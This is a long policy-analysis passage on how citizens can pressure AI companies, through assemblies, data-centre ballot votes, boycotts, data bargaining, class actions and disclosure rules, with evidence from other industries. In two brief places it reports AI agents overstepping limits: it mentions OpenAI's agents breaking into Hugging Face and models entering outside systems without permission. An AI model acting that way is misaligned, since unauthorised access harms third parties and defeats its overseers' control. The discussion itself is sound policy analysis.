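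A deliberative poll works in much the same way, but measures participants' opinions before and after. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes one that brought 523 Americans to Dallas in 2019. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21% once participants had discussed what it would cost. The two parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 most divisive proposals. The proposals were not about AI, but the results suggest that a poll on an unfamiliar policy may not predict what people will think after discussing it at length. They also show how much power lies with the organisers, who choose the briefings and the experts.

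In November 2025, the EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss university, surveyed 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland and held an assembly of 40 citizens, who wrote 20 proposals (*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The survey is the better guide to how common an opinion is. With only 40 people, a vote of 24 to 16 has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it can't show that most of the population would agree. The assembly's advantage is that its members can write and defend proposals, which a tick-box survey doesn't allow.

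Governments can easily ignore a citizens' assembly's recommendations. In November 2026, about 150 randomly chosen Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on subjects including AI and social media. The Commission said the proposals would "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, but this does not commit it to adopting any of them. In Ireland, citizens' assemblies helped prepare the referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion. An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended one on AI, Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports. The committee's vice chair was still asking for it in June, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

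Taiwan did more with its citizens' advice. In 2024 about 450 people discussed online scams that used AI-generated images of celebrities, and that summer the legislature passed a law requiring advertising platforms to check who their advertisers were.

Hardly anyone campaigns for citizens' assemblies on AI. A British petition, *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament. It called for the government to enact everything the assembly recommended, which would have let a few dozen unelected people overrule Parliament. Campaigners could more reasonably ask ministers to promise in advance to answer each recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for any they reject.

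AI companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a small model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI asked a similar number of people in several countries how its models should behave, and changed some of its published guidelines. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) argues that AI tools could let companies and governments consult far more people and make sense of their answers. Rose leads AI work at IBM but writes in a personal capacity.

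These consultations can improve a product, but the company picks the question and may ignore the answer. Companies have mostly asked how a chatbot should talk, not whether to release it. In October 2026 Altman said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. An assembly could discuss which harms, and how many, are acceptable. A citizens' group invited to a consultation could ask whether it can discuss this, and whether the company will publish the suggestions it rejects.

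### The data centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. The industry won only in Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026), which uses figures from the election website Ballotpedia and the broadcaster CNBC. Capital B, a news site that covers Black communities, reports that citizens started more than half of the measures.

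Other trackers counted 44, 45 or 47 measures, some of them before all the votes were counted. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* used a tally from early the next morning, when 33 of 45 restrictions had passed, six seemed likely to pass, one had failed and five places had not reported any results. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives a Ballotpedia figure of at least 50 for the whole year.

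The count also depends on what a tracker treats as one measure. Ohio's total of 21 includes four votes on neighbouring plots in Wilmington, and counting those as one would give 18. Voters in Piqua and Urbana removed four officials in recall votes connected with data centres, and adding those to the 21 would give 25. The trackers show the same pattern, so a group can quote any of them as long as it says what the number covers.

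The ballot measures on data centres were local and varied a good deal, as WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) shows. No state banned data centres, despite the title of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

| Place in Ohio | What the measure did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sunbury | banned data centres above 25 megawatts | 79% in favour |
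| Hubbard | banned all data centres | 76% in favour |
| Grove City | required a citywide vote on any very large development | 54.6% in favour |
| Perry | made developers post a bond to back their promises on jobs and tax before receiving incentives | 87% in favour |
| Wilmington | reversed the rezoning of more than 500 acres | at least 79% for each reversal |
| Monroeville | asked, without binding the village, whether to allow data centres | 87% against |

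Ohio's 11 bans won an average of 73% of the vote. Perry's demand for a guarantee was more popular than any of them, which suggests that many residents wanted better terms as well as the right to refuse. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Some votes in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory.

Most of the Ohio bans start at 25 megawatts. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a site of that size could hold about 17,000 chips, which is near the bottom of the range for training a frontier model. Meta's planned data centre in Piqua would draw up to 1.4 gigawatts, or 56 times the limit.

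The industry heavily outspent its opponents. *Data Centers Are on the Ballot* (Clark, 2026) reports that in the Ohio city of Oregon, the developer Vantage and four union groups had put $335,000 into fighting a ban by late October, while its supporters had raised $4,600, a ratio of about 73 to 1. The ban passed with 61% of the vote. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, puts the national ratio at about 100 to 1, though it has an interest in a dramatic figure. Neither ratio counts the value of volunteers' time.

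An NBC News exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Voters could call several things major, so the 56% doesn't mean that AI decided most votes. In another large survey, about nine in ten voters said the same of the cost of living, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres mattered to more than half of voters but were not the most crucial issue.

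### Why small groups won

Much of the burden of a data centre falls on the few thousand people who live near it. They can see the site, hear the generators and read their electricity bills, so they don't need to study AI to know what they might lose. Signing a neighbour's petition takes a minute, and voting on a local measure takes little extra effort for someone already at the polls. The obstacles that normally keep large groups from acting were therefore unusually low. Residents of the next town can also see from each lopsided result how many of their own neighbours may be willing to act.

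They also had the legal power to put a measure on the ballot without anyone's permission. MultiState counts 23 states that allow citizen-initiated ballot measures and notes that many communities turned to local votes after Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium. In Ohio, a committee called Conserve Ohio, founded by a Republican and a left-leaning independent, helped ten towns put similar charter amendments on the ballot. Each town could adapt a text that lawyers had already drafted.

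The experience of Upper Sandusky shows how easily a petition can fail. Residents first heard that they needed 155 valid signatures. They handed in 301, of which officials accepted 192, and then learned that the city's charter required 212. They collected 50 more just before the deadline, and officials accepted 37, for a total of 229. Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* quotes an organiser's account. Officials had accepted only 64% of the first batch, so the safe target would have been:

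212 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 332 signatures

Officials in Janesville, Wisconsin, certified only 12 more signatures than the 3,915 required, according to Ballotpedia's *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative requiring approval* (2026).

Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists several other campaigns that never reached a vote. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax incentives. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the ordinance that residents wanted to vote on, and the mayor said the council could pass the same ordinance again at its next meeting. A group should have a lawyer check the city charter before it prints petitions.

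The count of 40 wins in 41 leaves out these failures. It also leaves out places where nobody tried, and people in those places may have minded least.

The industry's two clearest wins came where construction had already begun. In Harwood, a town of about 800, work started less than a month after residents learned of the project. The mayor and the chamber of commerce opposed a measure to add public hearings, and a councilman feared that the developer would move its site and the tax revenue out of the city. "Even I would've voted no," the organiser, Michael Swartz, said of the ballot wording, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

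About 65% of voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved bonds for a data centre on 1 December, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). The developer had given the local schools $150,000. An opponent thought this had helped win people over, while a supporter said residents had changed their minds after talking to neighbours and officials. Once construction is under way, people may reasonably ask what the town can get from the project.

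### Secrecy agreements between developers and towns

Many Clarksville residents did not know about the project until construction began, although the city had held several public meetings. In some places, developers have officials sign non-disclosure agreements before revealing the company's name or how much power and water the site needs. Capital B reports that technology companies have made such agreements with elected officials across the South.

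Developers have a reason for secrecy at first, because landowners raise their prices when they hear that a rich company is buying, and a competitor may go after the same power supply. That reason disappears once the developer has secured the land. Secrecy about water use is especially hard to defend, because residents share the supply. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued to keep a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centres used. The city gave up the following year, and the records showed that Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water.

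A group can request the secrecy agreement under the state's public records law. A contract normally can't override that law, though the usual exception for trade secrets may apply. The group could also ask the council to require the company's name, maximum power and expected water use to be public for at least 60 days before any vote.

After the elections, Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said the industry needed to work on transparency "so communities actually know what these projects are", according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*.

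### What the votes do not reach

Most voters seem to have acted on local concerns, not on how companies train AI. WVXU's reporter found people in several Ohio communities worried about electricity bills, and others who objected to noise, pollution and water use. When respondents to the August survey gave reasons in their own words, the environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15%, distrust of AI and its companies in 13%, and utility costs in 10%. Bills may therefore have mattered less than campaign advertisements suggested.

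Still, CBS News found that people who thought AI would do more harm than good tended to oppose data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. A general dislike of AI may make people less willing to put up with the noise from a data centre.

The companies responded to voters' complaints. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of its data centres' electricity and infrastructure and announced new environmental plans. The vote was about zoning, so it was unlikely to lead OpenAI to promise anything about testing models.

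A developer can also build elsewhere. WVXU expects most projects that already have permits to go ahead, and analysts cited in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* think others may move to different states. If Sunbury's ban sent a data centre to Indiana and delayed it by six months, the company would train the same model later, with the same safety tests.

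Restrictions in many places at once would be harder to avoid. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. If those restrictions slowed construction, they could slow AI development as a whole, but they would affect careful developers and medical models along with careless developers and dangerous models.

Conserve Ohio wants a constitutional amendment that would ban data centres above 25 megawatts across the state. It needs valid signatures equal to 10% of the votes in the last race for governor. The high November turnout that helped the local campaigns also raised the requirement from about 413,000 signatures to more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026), and the group had collected about 150,000.

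### Money and candidates

Legislators make the laws about AI training and testing, so AI companies and their critics both spend money on elections. Clark reports that campaigns spent about $173 million on advertising about data centres, almost all of it negative. Capital B reports that Elon Musk gave $474 million to Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favour AI, more than any other individual has given in one election cycle. Musk also has interests in rockets, cars and much else, so the whole sum should not be counted as AI money. In California, Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of contributions to state legislative races.

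Opponents of data centres attacked several candidates who went on to lose. In Alabama, the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, spent $300,000 on advertisements against Rhett Marques, a Republican who supported data centres. In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45.1%. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium.

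Scott Wiener, who has written AI laws including SB 53, still won a seat in Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that William Lawrence of Michigan also won a seat after campaigning against local data centres and for a pause in AI development.

These results are weak evidence that the attacks worked, because Republicans lost all over the country in an election dominated by prices. A fair test would compare Republicans attacked over data centres with similar Republicans who weren't. If the first group lost 6 points since the previous election and the second lost 5, the attacks might explain about 1 point. Keith Durkin, who directs Ohio Northern University's public policy institute, told FOX 2 Detroit that it was "difficult to draw a direct causal line" to candidates' defeats.

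Politicians' actions before the election may be better evidence of pressure. In 2025 Abbott said Texas would be the epicentre of AI development. On 21 September 2026 he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data centre permits. Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and the state shut down its automatic permit system. Opponents had changed a policy before the election, which Abbott still lost.

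AI interests have also campaigned against individual critics. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. He has since co-founded Who Decides, which aims to build support for AI safety among Democrats before the 2028 election. The group says it has raised $10 million and hopes to raise another $20 million.

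A small group can't compete with sums like these, but it can send every candidate the same three questions and publish the answers side by side. In the United States, a charity may spend a limited amount on ballot measures but may not support or oppose a candidate. A group with charitable status should take legal advice before publishing anything that reads like an endorsement.

### Boycotts and large customers

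Customers can act without waiting for an election. If a million people cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions to OpenAI, the company would lose $240 million a year, about 0.6% of its annual revenue of more than $40 billion. People who use the free version have even less financial leverage, because serving them costs the company money.

A boycott can still work by embarrassing a company. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American firms and found that they worked more through press coverage and damage to reputation than through lost sales. In early 2026 many people deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, and Anthropic's rival app rose to the top of Apple's download chart. Within days Altman admitted that the deal had been rushed, and OpenAI added wording on domestic surveillance. Staff and reporters were also criticising the deal, so it is unclear how much the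 boycott contributed.

That boycott had a clear demand and an easy substitute. A campaign against every frontier developer would have neither, and many people use AI inside search engines or office software without choosing to. Boycotts also help rivals, which may be no better. A group should check that the company it recommends has done what the boycott demands.

Institutions can bargain with far more money than individual customers. A school district that buys 50,000 licences at $50 each per year spends $2.5 million a year, and it can ask for the safety results that makers of AI agents seldom publish. Parents can press an elected school board to make disclosure of those results a condition of the contract. The company might share them only with the district, so the contract should also let parents see them.

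### Bargaining together over data

People supply AI companies with information as well as money. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users should negotiate together over the information they produce. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. A company that can gather and process enormous amounts of it then keeps most of the value, and the people who produce it have less reason to produce more.

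Suppose 1,000 local newspapers each own an equal share of the news that a developer wants. If one refuses to sell, it withholds only 0.1%, which the developer will hardly miss, but if 800 refuse together, they withhold 80%. They could appoint an organisation to negotiate for all of them, as songwriters have long done through the American licensing body ASCAP. Vincent and colleagues want such organisations to bargain over payment, what companies may use the data for and what they must report. A contract could therefore require companies to disclose some of the information about training data that they have stopped publishing voluntarily.

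The plan has practical problems. Developers have already copied much of the public internet, and a newspaper that stays out of the group may sell its articles at a good price while the others hold out. Members also have to block automated copying, or developers can take their articles without paying. New work gives members the most leverage because no company has copied it yet.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it can be illegal for competitors to agree on a price. ASCAP has operated under a court-supervised antitrust settlement with the US government since 1941. Vincent and colleagues ask competition authorities to clarify which joint ventures are lawful, and point out that US states may be able to protect some of them from antitrust law.

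They considered two alternatives, regulation and open models. They expect regulation alone to fall short because AI companies have political influence and governments struggle to coordinate. They doubt that open models will spread power widely if the best models stay closed or if people need capital to profit from open ones. These criticisms are fair, but a bargaining organisation big enough to matter could raise costs for small AI developers, who can't afford to license as much as Google can.

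### Class actions and the subscribers' suit

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of many who have the same complaint. If a company wrongly charged 4 million subscribers $10 each, none of them would hire a lawyer to get $10 back, but together they would have a claim for $40 million. The lawyers usually take the financial risk in return for a share of any award. A judge must first agree that the claims are similar enough to be heard together, and many companies' terms of service make customers take disputes to private arbitration one at a time.

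Anthropic settled a copyright class action for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each book. The company agreed to destroy its pirated copies but could keep the models it had already trained. A settlement can also end a case before the company's documents become public at trial, so a group that wants information should ask the lawyers early whether they will insist on publishing it.

Some customers object to slowing AI development, though most critics of AI companies want it slowed. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported their allegation that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported a slowdown. The subscribers' theory is that such an agreement would leave them paying the same for worse products, as drivers would if car makers agreed to stop improving their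 engines.

To win, the subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something. Similar public statements aren't normally enough in American courts, because rivals may reach the same opinion separately. The case still poses a problem for anyone who wants developers to slow down together, because an agreement that was firmer and easier to check would be better evidence against them in court. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

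The White House Accord, signed 11 days after the suit began, approves of regular meetings between the companies on safety standards. Austin thinks this looks like a soft waiver of antitrust law, but warns that the administration could still threaten to enforce the law against any coordination it dislikes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a joint body to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. A statute could protect specific safety agreements, such as a shared rule on when to delay a release, while leaving price agreements illegal. It could also require the companies to publish what they agreed, so customers could see whether safety was the real purpose.

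### Choosing between them

A group should choose its tactics according to who can make the change it wants. Residents who object to a data centre can use a local vote. A group that objects to how a company tests its models needs support from legislators or a very large customer, and a zoning campaign would mostly waste its volunteers' time. The costs below are rough and leave out unpaid work.

| Means | Cost to the organisers | Time | What it can change |
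|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | tens of thousands of dollars | weeks | what politicians believe is popular |
| Citizens' assembly | hundreds of thousands of dollars or more | months | the details of a policy, if officials have promised to respond |
| Local ballot measure | a few thousand dollars and many volunteers | six months to a year | where companies can build, and on what terms |
| Election campaign | $300,000 for advertisements in one House race | up to two years, then the time to pass a law | who writes the rules on training, testing and disclosure |
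| Boycott | very little | days to months | a product or contract that embarrasses the company |
| Pressure through a large customer | very little | one contract cycle | safeguards and information for that customer |
| Bargaining over data | legal fees, shared among members | years | payment, permitted uses and reporting on training data |
| Class action | little, if lawyers take the risk | years | compensation, and practices that broke the law |

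## Judging whether disclosure and pressure changed anything

A group that has campaigned for a year will want to know whether the company behaves differently as a result. Signatures, hearings and published pages are easy to count, but a company can publish 200 pages and carry on as before. Researchers have studied the same problem in other industries where governments made businesses publish facts about hygiene, pollution or injuries.

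### The chain from information to changed behaviour

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compares 18 disclosure policies and examines eight American ones closely. According to the book, a policy works only if people receive the information, understand it and change what they do, and the company then notices and changes what it does.

Suppose a law makes chatbot companies publish how often their products give children dangerous advice. Of 1,000 parents, 300 see the figure, half of those understand it, and a fifth of those switch to a safer product:

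1,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 30

A company could easily miss 30 departures among its usual monthly losses. If the figure appeared on the sign-up page and 900 parents saw it, 90 would switch. A longer report would not lead more parents to see the figure, and fewer might understand it.

Disclosure can change behaviour without achieving its purpose. For example, nutrition labels may lead shoppers to buy biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, which would not reduce heart disease.

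Disclosure can work even when ordinary customers don't use the information. American banks have to publish figures on whom they lend to, by race and income. Few people who want a mortgage look at these figures, but community groups and regulators do. Regulators consider a bank's lending record when it asks to merge with another bank, and banks tended to improve their lending before they applied. Fung and colleagues rated this disclosure policy highly effective.

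### Where the chain breaks for AI

Much of the information never reaches the public. California's incident reports go to officials, and a school that buys an AI agent may find no safety results.

People may not understand the information they receive. American employers must give workers data sheets on hazardous chemicals, but in one study that Fung and colleagues cite, workers understood only about 60% of the contents. A frontier developer's risk report is harder to read than these sheets. Simplifying the report helps only if readers can tell from it what to do. After 2001 the US government announced the terrorist threat as one of five colours, which gave people almost no information about how to protect themselves. Similarly, a developer's statement that its model has "high" hacking ability may prompt a bank to check its software, but it gives a household little to act on.

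Information can also come too late. Large American employers must give 60 days' notice before they close a plant, but by then they have already decided to close it, and they have rarely reversed the decision. A transparency report that a company publishes on the day it releases a model has the same weakness.

Finally, the company has to know why people are acting. If 10,000 customers cancel, its managers may blame the price or a rival's new model, so a group can ask its members to state their reason when they cancel. AI companies can respond to pressure faster than carmakers could. A developer can change a chatbot in days, whereas carmakers needed three or four years to redesign a vehicle that rolled over too easily.

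Disclosure and pressure worked in 2024, when Vox published OpenAI's exit agreements and the company dropped the worst terms within about a week. The terms were easy to understand, and staff and recruits had a direct stake in them.

### What happened with restaurants, water, mines and factories

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene to display in their windows. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose. Where restaurants had to display their grades, revenue rose 5.7% at those with an A and fell 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. Jin and Leslie also checked admissions for other digestive illnesses, which cleaner kitchens should not affect.

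*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people cited that 20% figure in 61% of the debates it identified about adopting restaurant grades. The paper reproduced the result, then extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak around 1994. The original method also showed the same "effect" in other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, and the effect disappeared when the paper used a better comparison.

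Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal that the decline was still clear when compared with central and northern California. They accepted that it was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak alone would explain the same pattern. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on inspection scores and revenue, so the evidence that grades changed how diners and restaurants behaved is stronger than the evidence that they reduced hospital admissions. This also weakens *Full Disclosure*, which treats Los Angeles as one of its best cases.

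Where information appears can matter as much as what it contains. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning cut it by a further 9%.

The evidence on drinking water is similar. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and broken rules. The economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their violations by 30 to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57%. Large and small suppliers differ in other ways, so the policy may not explain all of the reduction.

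In a later paper, Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe found evidence that suppliers were also taking extra samples to avoid breaking the rule on bacteria. A large supplier broke the rule if more than 5% of its samples in a month tested positive. If three out of 40 samples tested positive, the share was 7.5%, but adding 21 clean samples lowered it to 4.9%.

The study of mines may be the most useful for a group with little money. A 2010 law made companies that report to the US financial regulator include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already find those records on a government website, but the financial reports brought them to investors. Hans Christensen and three colleagues compared these companies' mines with mines not covered by the law. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%.

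The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, makes American factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases fell by nearly half over the following decade or so. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out, according to the economist James Hamilton. The companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than their competitors did. But nobody had collected comparable figures before reporting began, and factories across the country started reporting at the same time, so it is hard to say how much pollution would have fallen anyway. Some of the reported cuts were "paper reductions", in which a company changed how it estimated its releases. Fung and colleagues judged the inventory moderately effective and found that regulators and executives used it far more than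 neighbours did.

### Which of these features AI disclosure has

| What helped elsewhere | Example | AI companies now |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the facts when they were deciding | hygiene grades in the window | safety results are mostly in long documents on company websites |
| Everyone used the same scale | one inspection system for all restaurants | each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds |
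| Somebody else took the measurement | county inspectors | mostly the developers themselves, though Illinois will require audits from 2028 |
| The users had a real choice or real power | regulators who could refuse a merger | large customers and some officials have it, but people who don't use the product have little |
| The company had something to lose | revenue and share price | contracts, scarce staff and investors' money |

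AI disclosure does best on the last row. A group could therefore ask AI companies to put safety information where investors will see it, as mine owners now do. If Anthropic goes ahead with its stock-market listing, for example, its annual report could include the number of times its models entered outside systems without permission. Investors would then see the figure, though they may care more about growth than safety.

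The problem in the second row is harder to fix. Letter grades work for kitchens because people broadly agree on what a dirty kitchen is. Without an agreed measure of the risk of losing control of an AI system, a single grade for that risk would look more certain than it was. A common scale is more realistic for narrower questions, such as how often a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice.

### Whether companies kept their promises

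In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, including promises to test their models and protect them from theft. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

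OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, while Apple, which had signed last, met 13%. The average was 52%, or 54% in the published version by Wang and colleagues. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so some companies may have kept promises without saying so. Other scores are too high. Four of the indicators concern labelling AI-generated audio and images, and many companies received those points because they made neither. This could raise a company's total by as much as 13 percentage points.

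The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because the companies might have done the same things without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently after signing. A year after the first pledges, the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* noted progress on testing but couldn't establish what the pledges had contributed. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, supporters said the pledges were faster and more flexible than laws and let officials see how a policy might work. This is a fair defence of the pledges as a first step, provided somebody checks the results before the next step.

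At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Four more companies signed later, and METR counted 12 of the 20 with published frameworks in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 well before publishing the model's safety documents. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that British lawmakers questioned the delay in light of the company's public commitments.

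Promises to hold back models have fared worse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model came close to their danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The companies already had competitors when they made the pledges, and pledges that lapse under competition don't help when they are most needed, though the companies can argue that pausing alone would only hand the lead to a less careful company. Weaker pledges don't always mean worse conduct, since OpenAI still held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, after the index came out.

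### The newest safety ratings

For the same index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Mistral | F | not graded |

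The overall grades hide large differences. Anthropic got a B for governance but only a D+ for its plans to deal with extreme risks from future systems, and that D+ was the highest grade any company got in that area. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments but still hadn't published a safety framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

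A lower grade does not necessarily mean that a company got worse. The institute added two indicators for this edition, on safety incidents and military use, and the panel gained a member. The institute also stopped collecting evidence before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the grades don't reflect how OpenAI handled the break-in.

The indicators behind a grade include whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed a call the institute organised in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence for now. A company can be careful and still disagree with that call. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, so outsiders can't remove the ones they object to and recalculate the grade. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and that poor disclosure can look like poor practice.

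Ratings can still be useful to campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an earlier ranking of technology and telecommunications companies by how they treated users' rights. The study found that the ranking gave social movements clear and newsworthy material. A group should quote the grade for the area it cares about and the reason for that grade.

### How to judge a campaign or a law

Before a rule takes effect, the group should write down four things:

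- an outcome that would matter even if nobody published a report about it
- a baseline, measured before the company knew the rule was coming
- a comparison with something similar that the rule doesn't affect
- a date for the verdict, and how large a change would count as success

Publishing these in advance makes it harder to change the target later. The outcome also has to be common enough to measure. If AI models caused four serious break-ins in an average year, a year with two or fewer would happen by chance about 24% of the time, so one good year would prove little. Ho and colleagues point to the same problem in the restaurant study, where a few outbreaks caused most of the hospital admissions and a short period could easily give a false impression of success.

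In an invented state, Lakeland, a bill in February 2028 requires every chatbot with more than a million users to show a safety figure on its sign-up page. An outside laboratory sends each chatbot 1,000 messages about dieting in the style of a 13-year-old, and the figure is the share of dangerous answers. The messages stay secret so that companies can't train on them. Smaller chatbots are exempt. Before the rule takes effect in July 2028, its supporters say that by January 2029 the share of dangerous answers should fall at least 2 percentage points more for covered chatbots than for exempt ones.

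The laboratory has tested four chatbots of each kind every January:

| Dangerous answers | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered chatbots | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| Exempt chatbots | 8% | 7% | 5.5% |

The supporters could truthfully announce that dangerous answers had halved in a year. But the exempt chatbots improved too, so the estimate of the rule's effect is the difference between the two changes:

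(3 − 6) − (5.5 − 7) = −1.5 points

This is short of the 2 points they had set as their target. They should also run the same calculation for the year before anyone proposed the rule:

(6 − 8) − (7 − 8) = −1 point

Before the rule, the covered chatbots were already improving by a point a year more than the others. If that had continued, the rule would account for only half a point of the estimated 1.5. The choice of messages alone gives that estimate a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, and with 200 messages per chatbot the margin would be about 3.1. With only four companies in each group, one new model could also shift an average. The rule may have helped a little or not at all, and its supporters should say so.

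Comparing Lakeland with a neighbouring state would not have worked, because companies usually offer the same model in both. The exempt chatbots are a good comparison only if they don't run on the covered companies' models, because improvements to those models would also improve the exempt chatbots.

The supporters can then look for the step that failed. If a survey finds that 70% of new users saw the figure but only 2% chose another chatbot because of it, more publicity would achieve little. Persuading school districts to refuse any product whose figure is above 2% might work better.

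A group that campaigned against a single decision won't have such a table, but it can check whether the company did what the group asked, how soon it acted, and whether rivals that faced no pressure made the same change. If all those rivals did, the campaign probably wasn't the cause.

### Changes that look like success

A longer report is easy to mistake for a better one. The Future of Life Institute found that five leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. A group can count the promises that outsiders could catch a company breaking, and check whether that number has grown along with the report.

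A new committee matters only if it can stop something and has shown that it will. The group can ask the company what the committee has delayed or changed. If the company won't answer, the group shouldn't count the committee as an achievement.

The company may also have planned the change before the campaign began. Old job advertisements, investor filings and earlier versions of a policy can reveal this. For instance, the safety frameworks that large developers had before SB 53 are not evidence that the law worked.

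Incident counts can mislead because reported incidents can rise while actual incidents fall, or the reverse. If 10 incidents happen in one year and companies report 30% of them, the public hears of 3. If 8 happen the next year and companies report 75%, the public hears of 6.

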